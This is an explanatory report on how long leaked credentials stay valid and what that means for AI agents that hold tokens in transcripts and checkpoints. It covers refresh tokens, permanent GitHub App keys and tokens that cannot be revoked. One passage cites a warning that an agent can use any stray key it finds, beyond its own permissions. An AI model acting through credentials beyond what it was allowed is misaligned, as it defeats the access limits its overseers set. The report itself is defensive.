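The median of 784 days in Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) covers only credentials that still worked when tested, so it does not show how long a leaked key typically lasts. The researchers searched a copy of public code completed on 7 August 2025 and tested the credentials on 27 and 28 July 2026, so every credential was at least 354 days old. On the other hand, they dated each leak by the last change to its file, which makes some leaks look more recent than they are.

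Owners can be slow to revoke leaked credentials even after a public warning. Truffle Security's *CISA's Leaked Admin GitHub Token Remained Live 2 Days* describes an administrator's GitHub token from the US cybersecurity agency that still worked two days after the journalist Brian Krebs reported the leak.

Both companies sell secret detection, and all three studies cover public code rather than agent transcripts. Evidence from private machines is more mixed. GitGuardian analysed what the Shai-Hulud 2 malware had collected from 6,943 machines, most of them build machines. Of 33,185 distinct secrets, at least 3,760 (11%) still worked. The 64% figure is much higher, but it counts only secrets that had worked at the start. Build machines also use many temporary tokens, and some owners may have revoked their secrets after the attack. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same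 machine.

### Where short lifetimes are hard to use

An agent that works for three days, or waits a weekend for a manager's approval, will outlast most temporary credentials. Amazon's role credentials, for example, last at most 12 hours. The usual solution is to get new access tokens with a refresh token, which often lasts much longer. GitHub's expiring user tokens last eight hours, but their refresh tokens last six months. If the transcript contains both, the exposure window is six months. A proxy or another program outside the agent's reach should therefore hold the refresh token.

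Some services replace the refresh token at every use. If a client presents an old token again, they treat it as stolen and revoke the whole series. This limits the value of a stolen copy, but it can also lock out a legitimate agent. An agent restored from last week's checkpoint may present a refresh token that has since been replaced, and the service can't distinguish this from theft.

A restored agent also needs new access tokens to replace the expired ones in its checkpoint, and the harness can request them through workload identity.

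Other temporary tokens depend on a permanent key. A GitHub App is a program with its own permissions on GitHub. It uses a private key to request access tokens that last an hour, but the key never expires. *Hundreds of Leaked GitHub App Keys Still Authenticate* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that GitGuardian found 4,802 such keys in public leaks and that 474 still worked. One, leaked in 2020, belonged to a testing tool that nobody had maintained for three years. Another belonged to an app of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and was revoked two weeks after GitGuardian reported it.

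Where a service offers only permanent keys, the owner can keep the key in a proxy and replace it regularly. Finding all such keys is a separate task. Smith (2026), in *GitHub Gives Enterprises a Full Count of Who Holds the Keys*, describes an inventory that lets companies flag GitHub credentials with no expiry date. Forgotten keys can also defeat the purpose of giving an agent a narrow, temporary identity. McDaniel (2026), in *AI Insider Threat*, points out that an agent can act through any key it finds in environment files, logs or command-line sessions, regardless of what its own identity permits.

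A short-lived token sometimes cannot be revoked before it expires. Many services check a token offline, using only its signature and the expiry time written inside it. This is fast and works even when the issuer is unavailable, but the service cannot detect that the issuer has cancelled the token. A stolen token therefore keeps working until it expires, even if the owner notices the theft at once. The service could check every request with the issuer or keep a list of cancelled tokens, but this adds traffic and another system that can fail. If tokens last only five minutes, a company may decide to wait for a stolen one to expire.
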